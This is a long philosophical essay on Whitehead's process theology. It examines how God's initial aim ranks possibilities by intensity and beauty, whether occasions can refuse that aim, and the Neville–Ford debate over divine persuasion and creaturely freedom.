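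Later process writers often use the plural. *Conflicting Process Theodicies* (Edwards, 2019) says David Ray Griffin, who co-edited the corrected *Process and Reality*, holds that God persuades actual entities by providing them with "attractive open possibilities" for making their own decisions. This suggests that each occasion has several possibilities, though the phrase could also mean one for each occasion. In 2008 Cobb still listed it as an unsettled question whether the aim is always at a very specific satisfaction or is a more general lure towards value. He thought it safe to say that God is the reason more than one outcome is possible and that God aims at the greatest value possible.

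### What happens when the occasion doesn't take the best reply

On the ranked reading, if the letter's reader can't face a meeting, the explanation is next in God's order, as it was before the reader gave up on meeting. A reader who chooses it misses the ideal but still gets guidance from God. If the reader can't manage the explanation either, silence still ranks above anger. Even a very bad moment has a better and a worse way to continue, and the difference between them comes from God.

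God can include the angry answer in the order without recommending it. Whitehead says that God's ordering consists of "aversions and adversions" (p. 32), that is, pulls away from possibilities as well as towards them. God may feel averse to the possibility ranked last.

On the single-aim reading, the angry answer has no such place. It arises when the occasion alters its aim. The reader's resentment cuts "be honest and keep the friendship" down to "be honest", which the angry answer then realises completely. God gave the occasion no comparison between this altered aim and the other one it might have formed, "keep the friendship", which would have led to silence.

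The change can draw on the past, since Cobb holds that earlier occasions also contribute aims. A resolve to hit back, formed halfway down the first page, would be such an aim and would compete with God's. The occasion still doesn't create the possibility of an angry answer, since for Whitehead there are no new eternal objects, but only brings that possibility into this moment.

This affects what the reader is responsible for. Whitehead says that responsibility depends entirely on how the occasion modifies its aim (p. 224). On the ranked reading, the reader who sends the angry answer has passed over three replies that God valued more highly, while on the single-aim reading, the reader has dropped the friendship from an aim that included it. The better reply may leave a trace in either case, because Whitehead thinks that a feeling keeps "the impress of what it might have been, but is not" (p.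 227). Some of the regret people feel while still writing an angry letter could be such a trace.

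## By what standard does God rank possibilities?

Whitehead's God ranks possibilities by intensity, and even order and novelty "are but the instruments" of God's aim at it (p. 88). If God ranks a frank explanation above an angry answer, it is because the explanation offers more intensity, not because it is kinder or because friends owe each other honesty.

Occasions share this aim. The Whitehead Research Project's *Intensity and Subjectivity* (2008), an encyclopedia article by Judith Jones, quotes Whitehead's rule that an occasion aims at intensity of feeling both in itself and in its relevant future (p. 27). The relevant future is the part of the expected future that the occasion can help bring about and already feels with some force. For the person holding the unfair letter, it includes the friend opening the reply and probably the next few years of the friendship, but not the life of a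 stranger a century from now.

### Intensity and balance

Intensity in this sense comes from contrast, which for Whitehead means holding different things together so that each changes how the other feels. Suppose the letter hurts its reader, who is also fond of the friend. If neither feeling affects the other, there is no contrast. In a contrast, the hurt is sharper because a friend caused it, and the fondness has to accommodate the hurt. An angry answer that drops the fondness is simpler and, by this standard, usually less intense, however excited the reader is.

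The Whitehead Research Project article describes two opposite ways contrast can fail. A moment may contain too many unrelated things, such as the insult, the gas bill and the colour of the envelope, none of which strengthens any other. Whitehead calls this triviality. Everything may also blur into a general sense of grievance, which he calls vagueness. He writes that "intensity is the reward of narrowness." A strong moment still takes in a wide variety of material, but it gathers that material to a focus and leaves much of the background vague so that the focus stands out.

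Whitehead turns this into something like a rule when he discusses balance (p. 278). An occasion tends to realise as many possibilities as it can, provided they form contrasts. It achieves balance when none of them destroys contrasts that the others could have formed. For example, one sneer in a long reply can upset the balance by making the affectionate sentences near it read as sarcasm.

This balance also includes the future, because an occasion anticipates what will follow from it and has to fit that anticipation in with its other feelings. A letter-writer who already dreads the friend's silence next week, for example, is having a worse moment now. Whitehead therefore says that the aim at the present and the aim at the future are less divided than they look (p. 27).

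### Why beauty ranks above goodness

In *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), Whitehead analysed the same standard under the name of beauty. Cobb notes that "intensity" in *Process and Reality* loosely covers what the later book calls strength of beauty. Beauty has a minor form, in which the parts of an experience don't interfere with each other, and a major form, in which they also contrast and so strengthen one another. One of Whitehead's examples is the sculpted porch of Chartres Cathedral, where each statue has its own character and still contributes to the whole.

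*Divine Persuasion and the Triumph of Good* (Ford, 1967) describes the two sides of beauty as harmony and intensity. Harmony is easy to achieve without intensity, as in Ford's example of endlessly repeating dominant fifth chords in C major.

Beauty in this sense belongs to experiences. A statue, an idea or a generous act is beautiful only because it tends to produce beauty in someone's experience of it. On Ford's account, Whitehead ranks goodness below beauty partly because goodness is mainly a means. An act is good because of the experience it makes possible, while that experience is worth having for its own sake. Goodness is also narrower, because it concerns only what really happens, whereas beauty also includes appearance, or how an experience interprets what happens. Some readers have accused Whitehead of caring more about art than about good and evil. Ford replies that Whitehead wanted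 to place goodness within a larger value, not to belittle it.

"The real world is good when it is beautiful," Whitehead writes, and he calls beauty the one aim that justifies itself. He grants that a beautiful system can be evil on the whole if it prevents more beauty than it creates. A palace built by slaves would presumably fail this test. But most people would condemn the slavery without asking how much beauty it had prevented, whereas by Whitehead's standard we could condemn it only by counting the experiences the slaves could have had.

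For Whitehead, evil is the experience of destruction. It arises when two feelings are both present and at least one keeps the other from reaching its proper strength. His examples are physical pain, sorrow, horror and dislike. Merely leaving something out is not evil, since every finite moment leaves out nearly everything. Ford adds that evil destroys only what might have been, because whatever has already happened remains a fact. In his 1970 paper, Ford reads Whitehead as saying that no possibility is evil in itself, because each is good in its due season and does harm only when something realises it at the wrong time or alongside the wrong things.

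A God with this standard can rank a discordant possibility above a more peaceful one if it aims higher. Whitehead writes that "Perfection at a low level ranks below Imperfection with higher aim." He says the Greeks achieved a kind of perfection, which their successors repeated until it became lifeless. Without the barbarian invasions and the rise of Christianity and Islam, he imagines, the Mediterranean world would have had two thousand years of lifeless Greek art and barren argument between the same schools of philosophy. Discord helped because it pushed people towards new ideals. By the same reasoning, a meeting between the two friends could rank above a polite silence even though it might go badly.

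Whitehead knew the harm the invasions did. Early in the same book he recalls sentinels in North Italian towns praying for deliverance from the Huns. Still, the argument is easier to accept as a history of civilisation than as advice to someone living through an invasion.

### When the best is bad

Whitehead is harsher in *Process and Reality*, where he writes that God's desires "are seeking intensity, and not preservation" (p. 105). His reason is that the timeless ordering does not presuppose any particular things, so it contains nothing to preserve. On the same page he calls bringing societies into existence "purely subsidiary" to God's purpose of evoking intensity. A person is a society in his sense, so a person's survival seems to count in God's ranking only for the experience it makes possible, in that person and in others.

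Readers who hoped for a more protective God objected. *Ely on Whitehead's God* (Loomer, 1944) discusses a book by Ely, who concluded that the God of Whitehead's metaphysics "is not the God of religions". Loomer lists the relation between God's goodness and the preservation of the individual as one of the three central problems Ely raised.

Whitehead can answer that God's consequent nature retains everything that happens. Ely thought this did not follow from Whitehead's principles. Loomer replied that if God is concrete at all, God must preserve at least some values. Even if God keeps everything, the answer is incomplete, because keeping what someone has been is different from wanting that person to go on living.

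The best-known hard passage concerns the initial aim itself. The aim is the best the situation allows, and some situations allow very little. For a walker who has collapsed a day's journey from water, the best aim may be to lie still in whatever shade there is. Whitehead says that if the best is bad, we can personify God's ruthlessness as Ate, "the Goddess of mischief" (p. 244), who leads people to ruin in Greek myth. "The chaff is burnt," he adds, and he compares God's role to the remorseless working of things in Greek and Buddhist thought.

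Whitehead calls God's valuation inexorable, and neither love nor hatred for actual events can change it (p. 344), so the walker's thirst does not alter the ranking. This "ruthlessness" can hardly mean cruelty. A cruel God would pass over a better option to make the walker suffer, and here the past has left no better option.

Whitehead only partly assigns the ruthlessness to the timeless ordering and the kindness to the consequent nature. He links God's "necessary goodness" to the consequent nature (p. 345), but he returns to the Goddess of mischief on the last page of the book. Each creature feels an inward judge, "redeemer or Goddess of mischief", which is the creature's own life as God has received and transformed it (p. 351). This judge can be a source of distaste as well as refreshment.

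### Does the ranking make things good?

Plato's Socrates asked Euthyphro whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. A similar question arises about God's ranking. If God ranks the explanation first because it is good, then its goodness doesn't depend on God. But if God's ranking is what makes it good, God could apparently have made the angry answer good by ranking that first instead.

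The Ate passage shows that a possibility isn't good merely because it ranks first. The collapsed walker's best possibility ranks first but is still bad, presumably because it contains so little intensity and harmony. It is harder to say where the standard of intensity and harmony comes from.

Ford agrees with the medieval theologian Duns Scotus that what God wills is good because God wills it, but denies that this makes God capricious. God aims at beauty in God's own experience, which includes the experience of every creature. God therefore gives each occasion the aim that would add most to this beauty if realised. In doing so, God seeks the creature's good as well as God's own, and giving any other aim would frustrate God's purpose.

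This explains why God wouldn't rank the angry answer first on a whim, but not why God aims at beauty rather than, say, calm or the survival of as many creatures as possible.

Neville pressed this point three years later, arguing that because God's original ordering has no deeper reason behind it, God's goodness would be only a coincidence. Ford replied that the original decision creates the standard of goodness, so there was no separate standard that God could have failed to meet. Neville answered that whoever creates a standard need not meet it. He gave the example of Plato's Form of the Good, which is the norm for all finite things but not necessarily good itself, and suggested that goodness may be an ideal only for finite things.

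Neville himself held that God is as good as experience shows and no better. Ford objected that God would then also be as evil as creation is. Ford also thought that experience supports God's goodness, citing the growth of complex order in evolution, human moral aspirations and the religious experience of peace. Such evidence might show that God favours complexity and beauty, but it can't independently show that God is right to favour them if God's decision also settles what "right" means.

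The exchange also produced a dilemma about the basic principles of Whitehead's metaphysics. Ford holds that God created these principles and could have made them otherwise. Neville asks whether God had a reason for choosing them. If so, the reason was already a norm for God's decision, and God did not create it. If not, the principles could not have guided the decision that produced them, although Whitehead says God's act both exemplifies and establishes them. Ford answers that the decision has no stages, so there was never a moment when God had begun to decide but the principles did not yet exist. Neville replies that even in an act without stages, the principles must be either a norm for the act or a result of it.

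Whitehead's earlier work suggests a way to make the standard look less like a choice. The Whitehead Research Project article points out that in *Religion in the Making* he says zero intensity would mean "the collapse of actuality". Whatever exists then has some intensity because it exists. The Whitehead Research Project's *Cosmological and Civilized Harmonies* makes a similar claim: "To be is to be beautiful." If this is right, God did not pick intensity from a list of possible values, because without it there would be nothing to value. This helps Whitehead, but it doesn't show that more intensity is better than less. Every physical object has some size, but that doesn't make larger objects better. Whitehead still needs the premise that richer experience is better than poorer experience, which many people will accept but which doesn't follow from the argument about existence.

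The lack of a reason for the original ordering would matter less if God could revise it after meeting actual creatures. Felt argues that on Whitehead's and Ford's accounts, God is significantly free only in making the timeless ordering. God's later responses only apply that ordering, so God has no freedom left in dealing with individuals. Felt regards this as a defect and thinks it brings Whitehead close to Leibniz, whose God must choose the best of all possible worlds.

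Felt considers a radical remedy in which the timeless ordering would fix only what is possible and a general aim at value, and God would evaluate particular possibilities as cases arose. Each decision would help set the standard for later ones, as judges build up common law. Felt says these decisions would seem no more arbitrary than Whitehead's original ordering, but he rejects the idea because Whitehead's system doesn't allow anyone to separate what is possible from what is worth realising.

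Felt prefers a solution in which the intensity of God's feeling for individuals varies freely. This does not change how God ranks possibilities, but Felt says the variation has no reason beyond the act of love itself. Two people in equally bad situations might then receive unequal help for no further reason, which is hard to reconcile with Ford's defence of God against the charge of caprice.

### The good of the whole and the good of the creature

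Ford's claim that the aim serves both God and the creature assumes that their interests don't conflict. Cobb agrees that God's good and the world's don't conflict. The ideal strength of beauty is the same for both, so God's aim at God's own satisfaction isn't selfish, and we could equally call it an aim at universal satisfaction.

This is plausible for the world as a whole, but an individual creature is only a small part of the world. On Ford's own account of divine justice, God takes the side of every creature at once, and values each one's claim only as far as it is compatible with the claims of the others. A creature whose claim fits badly with the rest may therefore receive an aim that is best overall but not the one it would have chosen for itself. Whitehead describes an occasion's depth of satisfaction as "an intermediate step" towards the fulfilment of God's being (p. 105). He also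 says, correctly, that being a means does not exclude being an end (pp. 349–350), but a creature can be an end in itself and still lose out to others.

Whitehead's best reply is that a wide purpose enriches the person who has it. He says it adds to the scope of experience, though he admits that giving up immediate satisfactions for it looks like a sacrifice of harmony. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child loses sleep, but may not want to be anywhere else. The reply is much weaker for someone who suffers for the benefit of strangers and never learns of it, because then only God experiences the larger good.

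Ford discusses a related objection from George Thomas, that Whitehead's God seems to harmonise the world's discords in God's own experience without overcoming the evil in the world. Ford answers that even a perfect world tomorrow would do nothing for a baby who suffered today, because nobody can alter the past. Only God's experience can still transform what happened, and Whitehead says this transformed experience then affects the world. Ford's point about the past is strong, but the moment of suffering is over by the time God transforms it, so any comfort must go to later moments, in that life or in someone else's.

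Cobb allows that one tension remains even for God, between immediate and more remote intensity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an angry answer would give the present moment an intensity of 8 and its relevant future 2, while a frank explanation would give them 5 and 6. If present and future count equally, the explanation scores 11 and the angry answer 10. If the future counts half as much, the angry answer scores 9 and the explanation 8. Whitehead gives no units or weights. He calls God's ordering the "absolute standard" of intensity, but says it is neither great nor small, because it does not arise from any actual world (p. 47). He does say that most of morality depends on deciding what is relevant in the future (p. 27), and in this example that decision would determine which reply God ranks first.

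## Can an occasion refuse its initial aim?

An occasion cannot refuse to have an initial aim, but it can change that aim so much that the result is the opposite of what God wanted. The *Contextual Index* entries for pp. 244–245 support both claims. An occasion inherits the first stage of its aim from "the inevitable ordering of things", and the aim helps to bring the occasion into being as a subject, so no subject exists beforehand that could refuse it. But the inherited aim is incomplete, and its completion depends on the occasion, which Whitehead calls the "autonomous master" of its own concrescence.

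So even the moment that ends in an angry answer to the unfair letter began with an aim from God, and changed that aim as it developed.

Whitehead holds that the initial aim conditions whatever is original in an occasion but doesn't determine it (p. 108). The occasion is finally responsible for which lures take effect, and the freedom in the universe consists in this self-causation (p. 88). However much of an occasion we trace to earlier causes, including its emotions and even the stages of its aim, Whitehead thinks there is always a final reaction that is the occasion's own (p. 47). He uses "decision" in its root sense of a "cutting off" (p. 43), so an occasion can decide without conscious judgement.

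An occasion can exclude most possibilities outright, but it can't exclude its aim that way halfway through. In the 1967 essay, Ford explains that the occasion needs an aim throughout to unify its feelings, and that each stage of the aim must grow out of the one before. Within that limit, the occasion can keep modifying the aim until the original purpose is wholly excluded and the outcome expresses its contrary. Similarly, a ship can turn one degree at a time until it is sailing back to port, always on a heading that follows from the one before.

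### From an electron to a person

Occasions differ greatly in how far they can depart from their aims. According to Whitehead, the more intense an occasion's experience, the more it contributes of its own (p. 47). When the experience is very slight, the occasion's decision is negligible compared with what it receives from the past and passes on. An occasion in the life of an electron therefore does little more than repeat its predecessor.

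Cobb argues in *Man as Responsible Being* that the order of nature depends on limits to an occasion's freedom. A molecule could hardly last for centuries if each of its occasions were free to respond to the past in any way at all. A stone or a table has only whatever freedom its tiny members have. An occasion in a vegetable aims mostly at the health of the whole plant, and one in empty space may aim at little beyond its own trivial enjoyment. Cobb thinks that both can modify their aims, but only negligibly.

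Living things have more freedom. Whitehead writes that life "lurks in the interstices of each living cell" and of the brain (p. 105). He means that some occasions there have intense experiences without having to repeat an earlier pattern, so they can respond spontaneously. At the human end of the scale, Cobb says, a person may refuse the highest possibility available, and people commonly feel a gap between what they are and some ideal for their lives.

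According to Cobb, most human decisions still have no moral significance, because we attend to the world and not to our own choosing. To make a clear moral choice, people must be aware of themselves and of their alternatives. Whitehead suggests that there are perhaps ten occasions of experience in a second, and Cobb concedes that we rarely notice a single one. But we are aware of deciding over seconds or fractions of a second, and this awareness gives the occasions that follow more freedom. The letter's reader may have very little freedom in the first flash of anger and much more a minute later.

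At the other end of the scale, Baldwin (1973) says in *Evil and Persuasive Power* that a particle cannot decline the possibility that makes it vibrate. Whitehead explained the vibration of physical things by novelty that arises in an occasion's mental pole. A particle that only repeated its past would not vibrate. The change comes from a possibility, and ultimately from God. Baldwin's evidence that the particle cannot decline it is that light from sources billions of light years away shows the same regular spectral patterns.

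The spectra are good evidence that particles don't depart from the pattern in any way we can detect, but they don't show that a departure is impossible. The light comes from huge numbers of occasions, and tiny departures could cancel out. Whitehead's word "negligible" allows for this, while Baldwin's claim that the particle cannot decline rules it out. The difference hardly matters to physics, but it matters to Whitehead, who holds that every occasion has some freedom.

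### Three meanings of persuasion

If a particle can't decline a novelty from God, it seems strange to say that God persuades the particle. Baldwin answers that people who discuss Whitehead's God use "persuasion" in three senses and often shift between them. He was replying to the philosophers Peter Hare and Edward Madden, who argued that a good God would sometimes use coercion, as a good mother does when persuasion fails to keep her child from terrible habits.

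In one sense, coercion is efficient causation, in which the past acts on an occasion, and persuasion is final causation, in which a possibility attracts it. Vibration counts as persuasion in this sense because it starts from a possibility. Baldwin points out that the two words are misleading here. An occasion must resist some of this coercion, because if it kept everything from its past with equal prominence, it would be almost identical to its neighbours. And as the example of the particle shows, it can't always resist this persuasion.

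Persuasion can also mean offering an ideal that someone can responsibly reject. By this standard the particle's vibration is coerced, because the particle knows of no better or worse alternative and has no power to choose one. The aim of keeping a friendship is persuasive in both senses, because it attracts the letter's reader as a possibility and the reader can knowingly reject it.

In the remaining sense, which is closest to everyday usage, persuasion means telling people about the natural consequences of what they might do, and coercion means adding rewards or penalties. A mother persuades her child to stay out of the street by explaining how much it would hurt to be hit by a car, and coerces the child by threatening a spanking. Baldwin argues that such penalties cannot take away responsible freedom. When the Church threatened them, Giordano Bruno refused to recant and died, while Galileo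 pretended to recant, and Baldwin counts both as responsible choices.

Hare and Madden have this everyday sense in mind when they ask for more coercion, but Whitehead's God acts only through final causation and so can't physically pull the child out of the street. Their analogy therefore doesn't fit Whitehead's God very well, though their disappointment with such a God is still reasonable.

Threats from God are harder to classify. Baldwin treats them as information, because God's activity is part of how nature normally works, so a warning about what God will do is a warning about natural consequences. Ford, in *Divine Persuasion in the Old Testament*, counts them as coercion, because a threat leaves the possible actions unchanged but attaches such a bad consequence to one of them that nobody can consider it on its merits. Promises of reward can have the same effect.

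Ford's view is more convincing. A threatened person is in much the same position whether or not the one making the threat belongs to nature. An initial aim differs from a threat because it attracts the occasion by the value of the possibility and has no penalty attached. If the angry answer ends the friendship, the loss results from the answer itself.

### Could the same occasion have ended differently?

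An occasion that modifies its aim may still have no alternative. In Baldwin's account, the physical and mental sides of an occasion act on each other until they reach a single result. Some of the past and some of the aim drop out, and the occasion as a whole determines which parts. Baldwin calls this a kind of freedom, because the result comes from within the occasion. But if the two sides completely determine each other, a given past and aim can lead to only one result.

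On this account, an occasion's past and initial aim determine its outcome through the way the occasion fits everything together. If the reader's past and aim produce an angry answer, they would produce it every time, even though the aim comes from God. On the view that God's timeless ordering works as a fixed rule, the situation also determines which aim the occasion receives. The past and that ordering would then settle every reply to every letter, even though each occasion had modified its own aim.

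Baldwin accepts that responsibility requires more than this. The person must be conscious of a better and a worse alternative, and must be able to choose either one given the same past p and the same initial aim a. Baldwin says that any part of the synthesis where both conditions hold is a morally responsible free choice.

This doesn't explain how an occasion could meet the second condition for responsibility. Consciousness alone wouldn't be enough, since a person could be fully aware of four replies and still be bound to choose the last. Baldwin instead argues that Whitehead clearly meant to allow for choices that aren't bound in this way. As evidence, Baldwin cites a passage in *Adventures of Ideas* where Whitehead says that people conceive of ideals they may attain or miss, and praise and blame one another on that basis. Baldwin also cites a 1940 thesis in which Frances Murphy concludes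 that Whitehead gives some actual entities libertarian freedom, the power to choose either way under the same conditions.

Whitehead's text is less clear than this suggests, but on the whole it supports Baldwin. His rule that each concrescence is "internally determined and is externally free" (p. 46) could describe a process whose parts fix its result. But he then says that each concrescence has a free beginning in God's ordering of possibilities and a free conclusion in its own decision, and that nobody can trace antecedents that determine either (pp. 47–48). If the past and the aim determined the decision, they would be such antecedents. He also sees no reason why history could not have taken another course under the same principles (p. 47).

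Later writers disagree about whether Whitehead's view is libertarian or compatibilist. *Traditional Free Will Theodicy and Process Theodicy*, a reply to the philosopher Hasker, says that process theists believe in libertarian freedom and reject compatibilism, the view that an act can be free even if something else, whether God or molecules, fully determines it. *Incompatiblism and Compatiblism*, a University of Idaho teaching page, classifies Whitehead as a "teleological" compatibilist because each occasion determines itself by seeking its own end. The disagreement may be partly verbal. If self-determination counts as determinism, Whitehead is a determinist, but he holds that the last determining factor doesn't exist until the occasion makes its decision.

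This doesn't yet explain why an occasion decides one way and not the other. Cobb argues that if the person's state a moment earlier caused the decision, that state also had a cause, and so on back into the past, while a decision with no cause looks like chance. Cobb concludes that the self must determine itself within a single moment, and that this moment must have some duration. Whitehead's occasions meet this requirement, since each takes up a short stretch of time and forms itself as a whole.

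This probably doesn't get rid of chance. Imagine two readers with the same past, the same aim and the same feelings up to the point of decision. One writes a frank explanation and the other an angry answer. Whitehead's ontological principle allows him to say that each occasion is the reason for its own choice. A critic will reply that nothing about the two readers before the choice explains why they chose differently. Other theories of libertarian freedom face the same objection, and Whitehead has no special answer to it.

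Whitehead ultimately relies on our experience of approving of ourselves, reproaching ourselves, and holding people responsible. He says this element of experience is "too large to be put aside merely as misconstruction" and that it governs the whole tone of human life (p. 47). He adds that the inquisitors were free to think wrongly and Galileo to think rightly.

The appeal has some force, because a philosophy needs a good reason to ignore something so common in human life. But a determinist doesn't have to ignore it. People might blame one another and feel remorse because both change how people behave later, even if no one could have acted differently. Whitehead needs the more specific experience of having been able to do otherwise, which is harder to be sure of. And he appeals to human beings because their experience is the most open to us, so the argument gives much less support to freedom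 in electrons.

Responsibility also has to last longer than a tenth of a second. The friend who receives the angry answer will blame the person who wrote it, but the occasion that decided to write it is over. *Subjective Becoming* objects that Whitehead's model contains no lasting subject that could direct its own life, within limits, and respond to others over time. Whitehead's defenders can reply that the writer's later occasions inherit the decision along with the rest of the writer's character. This explains why the writer still feels guilty on Thursday about an answer written on Monday. It explains why the writer deserves the guilt only if inheritance is enough to make Thursday's writer the same person as Monday's, and Cobb admits that a Whiteheadian account of personal identity has limitations.

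### Is a departure ever an improvement?

Baldwin says that the initial aim, the best possibility for the situation, already contains as much novelty and complexity as is desirable. Creatures can therefore use their responsible freedom only to accept the aim or settle for something less creative. Baldwin finds the value of this freedom in voluntary love. People don't value a dog's instinctive affection in the way they value love from someone who could have withheld it. The stakes must also be high, so a freedom that makes great love possible also allows great harm. If a man's only free choice were which of his wife's cheeks to kiss, his freedom would hardly be worth having.

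Baldwin's argument assumes that the aim is complete when the occasion receives it. But the aim leaves some things for the occasion to settle (p. 224), and the occasion can settle them without departing from it. An aim at honesty and friendship doesn't contain the wording of the letter, so the reader who finds a tactful first sentence has added to the aim without falling short of it.

Cobb argues that people should not simply become as passive as possible, even though God's aim is better than anything they could work out and their own efforts seem only to spoil it. The aim is at intensity of experience, and the higher intensities require consciousness, self-awareness and eventually awareness of being free. Such awareness took billions of years to develop. The aim must therefore often be for a person to take responsibility and make a great effort to change, and waiting passively for guidance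 at that moment would depart from it. At other times, Cobb says, the aim may be a more relaxed acceptance of events, or a sudden love unrelated to duty.

### Can a person notice the aim?

Most of us would say we had been persuaded only if we knew that someone was making a case. In 1967 Ford argued that God's persuasion doesn't need this awareness, and he compared it with the "hidden persuaders" that influence people without their noticing. A person can follow an aim without knowing that there is one, though Ford thinks the aim can become conscious in people as ethical or religious aspiration. The letter's reader might simply feel that an angry answer would be unworthy.

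Whitehead traces a similar sense, that an outcome suits a situation, to God's ordering (p. 207). The reader may feel that meeting the friend is right without knowing how often such meetings go well, because this isn't a statistical judgement. Whitehead insists that such judgements are not religious and belong to a much lower level of experience than religious emotions.

It is harder to tell this feeling from others that resemble it. Cobb warns against identifying the initial aim with conscience, intuition or instinct. What people call conscience may be their parents' commands, or fear of the consequences. They may find an idea intuitively true because it pleases them, and instinct may come from the body. The initial aim doesn't come from society, the body or the person's own past. Cobb gives the example of someone brought up to feel obliged to maintain racial segregation, who still feels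 the obligation after coming to believe segregation is wrong. Such a feeling can be very strong and have nothing to do with God's aim. Cobb thinks people can become sensitive to the aim, but says this sensitivity must certainly be unconscious.

Baldwin also thinks that people easily confuse social convention with an intuition of the aim, and proposes testing intuitions by their results. Baldwin admits that the full harm of a choice may take a long time to appear. The test is also weak because we see the results only of what we did. If the meeting goes badly, the reader can't tell whether the choice was mistaken or the best of a poor set. A bad result may even come from the friend's refusal of an aim rather than the reader's.

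This makes it nearly impossible to know that one has refused God's aim, but it doesn't remove responsibility. Baldwin's conditions require only that a person sees one alternative as better than another and can choose either. The reader who thinks a frank explanation would be better but sends an insult meets the first condition, even with no opinion about where the better idea came from. A reader who sincerely believes the insult is the better reply, perhaps because of a harsh upbringing, may depart just as far from the aim but be much less to blame.

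### What follows a refusal

After a refusal, God gives the next occasion a new aim, the best one for a situation whose past now includes that refusal. While the angry answer is still on the desk, the best course may be to tear it up. Once it is in the post, the best may be to telephone the friend before it arrives. After the friend has read it, the best may be to apologize, though the apology may not succeed. Each aim is the best available at the time, but each tries to repair damage that following the first aim would have prevented.

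Cobb says the initial aims of later occasions in a person's life depend partly on how earlier occasions modified theirs. So a person who often gives in to resentment will tend to receive aims suited to a resentful person. They might need to aim at waiting an hour before replying, while someone calmer could aim at a generous reply straight away.

Ford finds the same pattern in the Old Testament, where the prophets' God is a "great improvisor and opportunist". If Israel won't carry out God's purpose, a faithful remnant may do it, and if the remnant fails, the task falls to one carpenter from Nazareth. Ford sees a similar history in evolution, in which amphibians, reptiles and marsupials came before most mammals.

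Accepting an aim also changes the situation, and can make more ambitious aims possible. In Ford's account, Abraham's journey created the conditions for a religion whose God no longer belonged to one place, and the memory of a promised land later gave Moses something to call people back to. God could then offer Moses an aim that would have meant nothing to Abraham's neighbours. Similarly, a successful meeting would let the two friends discuss things they had avoided for years.

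None of this guarantees that creatures will ever stop refusing. Ford mentions the early Christian theologian Origen's view that nobody can resist God's grace forever, but doesn't rely on it. Ford thinks the future holds real risk for God as well as for the world. Hare and Madden objected that the amount of evil in the world makes God look like a rather unpersuasive leader, and that it is too convenient to credit God with all the growth and blame the world for all the refusals.

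Baldwin replies that the number of refusals doesn't measure the strength of the persuasion. God's persuasion always succeeds with a creature that can't decline, such as the vibrating particle, but no amount of persuasion could guarantee success with a person who can responsibly decline. Martyrs show that even the threat of death can't guarantee it. Baldwin is right about guarantees, but Hare and Madden need only claim that stronger persuasion tends to succeed more often. A good teacher can't force any pupil to care about algebra, yet usually persuades more of them than a bad one does. If most people refuse their best possibilities most of the time, that is at least some evidence that God's aims attract them only weakly.

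Ford replies that only widespread cooperation with God would be a fair test, and he cites the early Church and the first spread of Islam as cases where such cooperation succeeded. But if aims are as hard to recognise as Cobb and Baldwin say, nobody can establish independently when people are cooperating with God. Whether a movement succeeded would then be the main evidence of whether its members had followed God's aims.

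## Does an aim that every creature must receive limit its freedom?

An occasion can't avoid God's aim the way a person can usually avoid unwanted advice, because it begins with that aim. In 1970 Neville argued that having to begin this way limits a creature's freedom, whatever the creature then does with the aim. He and Ford were still arguing about God's part in creatures' decisions in the 1990s.

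### God as an overbearing parent

Neville starts from Whitehead's view that an occasion is free because it settles for itself what it will finally become. Everything it has received narrows that choice. For example, the reader of the unfair letter can't make the letter kind and has to deal with the insult in some way.

The occasion also receives an aim from God, which matters more than most of what it receives because it fixes the purpose with which the occasion begins. Neville concludes that the more God settles what the occasion should become, the less the occasion can settle for itself. It may always keep some room for its own emphasis, but God still gives it intentions, much as other people do.

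Neville compares God to an overbearing mother who structures all her child's possibilities and keeps insisting on values of her own choosing. He thinks those values are arbitrary, since God's original ordering has no reason behind it. His less familiar objection is that God keeps everything creatures do in God's own life, so nobody can finally damn themselves. Neville regards the power to do so as a touchstone of freedom.

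Whitehead's defenders can answer that limits are valuable, because an occasion that left nothing out would have no character. Neville agrees but asks who sets the limits. On Whitehead's own theory, an occasion is free only to the extent that it sets them itself.

### Ford's reply

In the reply that Neville printed, Ford denies that God is one more item for the occasion to deal with. An occasion has to unify the many things it inherits, and it uses the aim to do so. Without an aim it would have no basis for choosing anything, so the aim can hardly take away choices that wouldn't otherwise exist. Unlike the child in Neville's comparison, who exists before her mother intervenes and has wishes that her mother can override, an occasion has no earlier self with wishes of its own.

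Ford adds that an occasion can set God's guidance aside as it develops, but it must still unify its particular past. For Ford, this past is what limits the occasion from outside.

Ford explained why in a companion paper. Every past event is finite, meaning that one thing happened and its alternatives didn't, and this restricts what can happen next. If the friend wrote "selfish", no reply can start from a world in which the friend wrote "busy". God's preference for a meeting excludes nothing in this way, so for Ford only the past strictly coerces. Even a threat doesn't coerce in this strict sense, because a person can defy it and accept the consequences.

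### Neville's rejoinder

Neville grants that God doesn't limit creatures from outside merely by creating the general structure that all activity needs. He objects to the particular value that God urges upon each occasion. He points out that an occasion also can't exist without a physical past, and Ford himself says that the past limits it. So something can be necessary for freedom and still restrict it.

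Ford never quite answers this question. He shows that an occasion needs some initial aim, but not that it needs the one God prefers. An initial aim is like a child's first language. Without one she couldn't say anything, so it would be odd to complain that it takes away her freedom of speech. But she didn't choose it, and it makes some things much easier to say than others.

Neville also rejects the usual defence that God persuades as a final cause and doesn't coerce as an efficient cause, because he thinks God's value influences an occasion in the same way as the values of past occasions do. He says that both enter the occasion at the start as data, that the occasion feels both as lures while it forms, and that it can drop either before it finishes.

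He then presents a dilemma. If God's value automatically attracts the occasion more than other values do, God limits freedom more than anything in the physical world does. If God's value is only one among several, and the occasion is completely free to choose a lesser one, God limits freedom exactly as other things do.

"Exactly" goes too far. The insult gives the reader a fact and also a pull towards hostility. The reader can drop the hostility but is stuck with the fact. God's aim consists almost entirely of a pull, so an occasion can leave more of it behind. (The exception is the occasion's region of space and time, which the occasion has no say in.)

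A stronger attraction also doesn't obviously mean less freedom. Someone offered an excellent job and a dull one is as free as someone offered two dull ones, though their choice is much easier to predict. It would be more worrying if people couldn't recognise the attraction or think about it, and Cobb and Baldwin both admit that God's aim is hard to tell from other feelings.

Ford's reply barely addresses one part of the objection. He defends the occasion's freedom to decide what to do with its options, but the mother in Neville's comparison also decides what the options are.

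### The stacked deck

Neville developed the criticism in *Creativity and God* (1980), and Hartshorne, Cobb and Ford each replied in *Three Responses to Neville's Creativity and God* (1980). According to Hartshorne, Neville reasons that an infinitely resourceful God could persuade us to do exactly what the initial aim calls for, so we aren't free after all. Hartshorne answers that the aim is only an outline, and nobody could do "exactly" what it calls for because nothing is fully definite until the occasion has finished. This answers the point about exactness but not the worry about pressure. A God who could get every letter-writer to stay within the outline "be honest and keep the friendship" would already have decided most of what matters about the letters.

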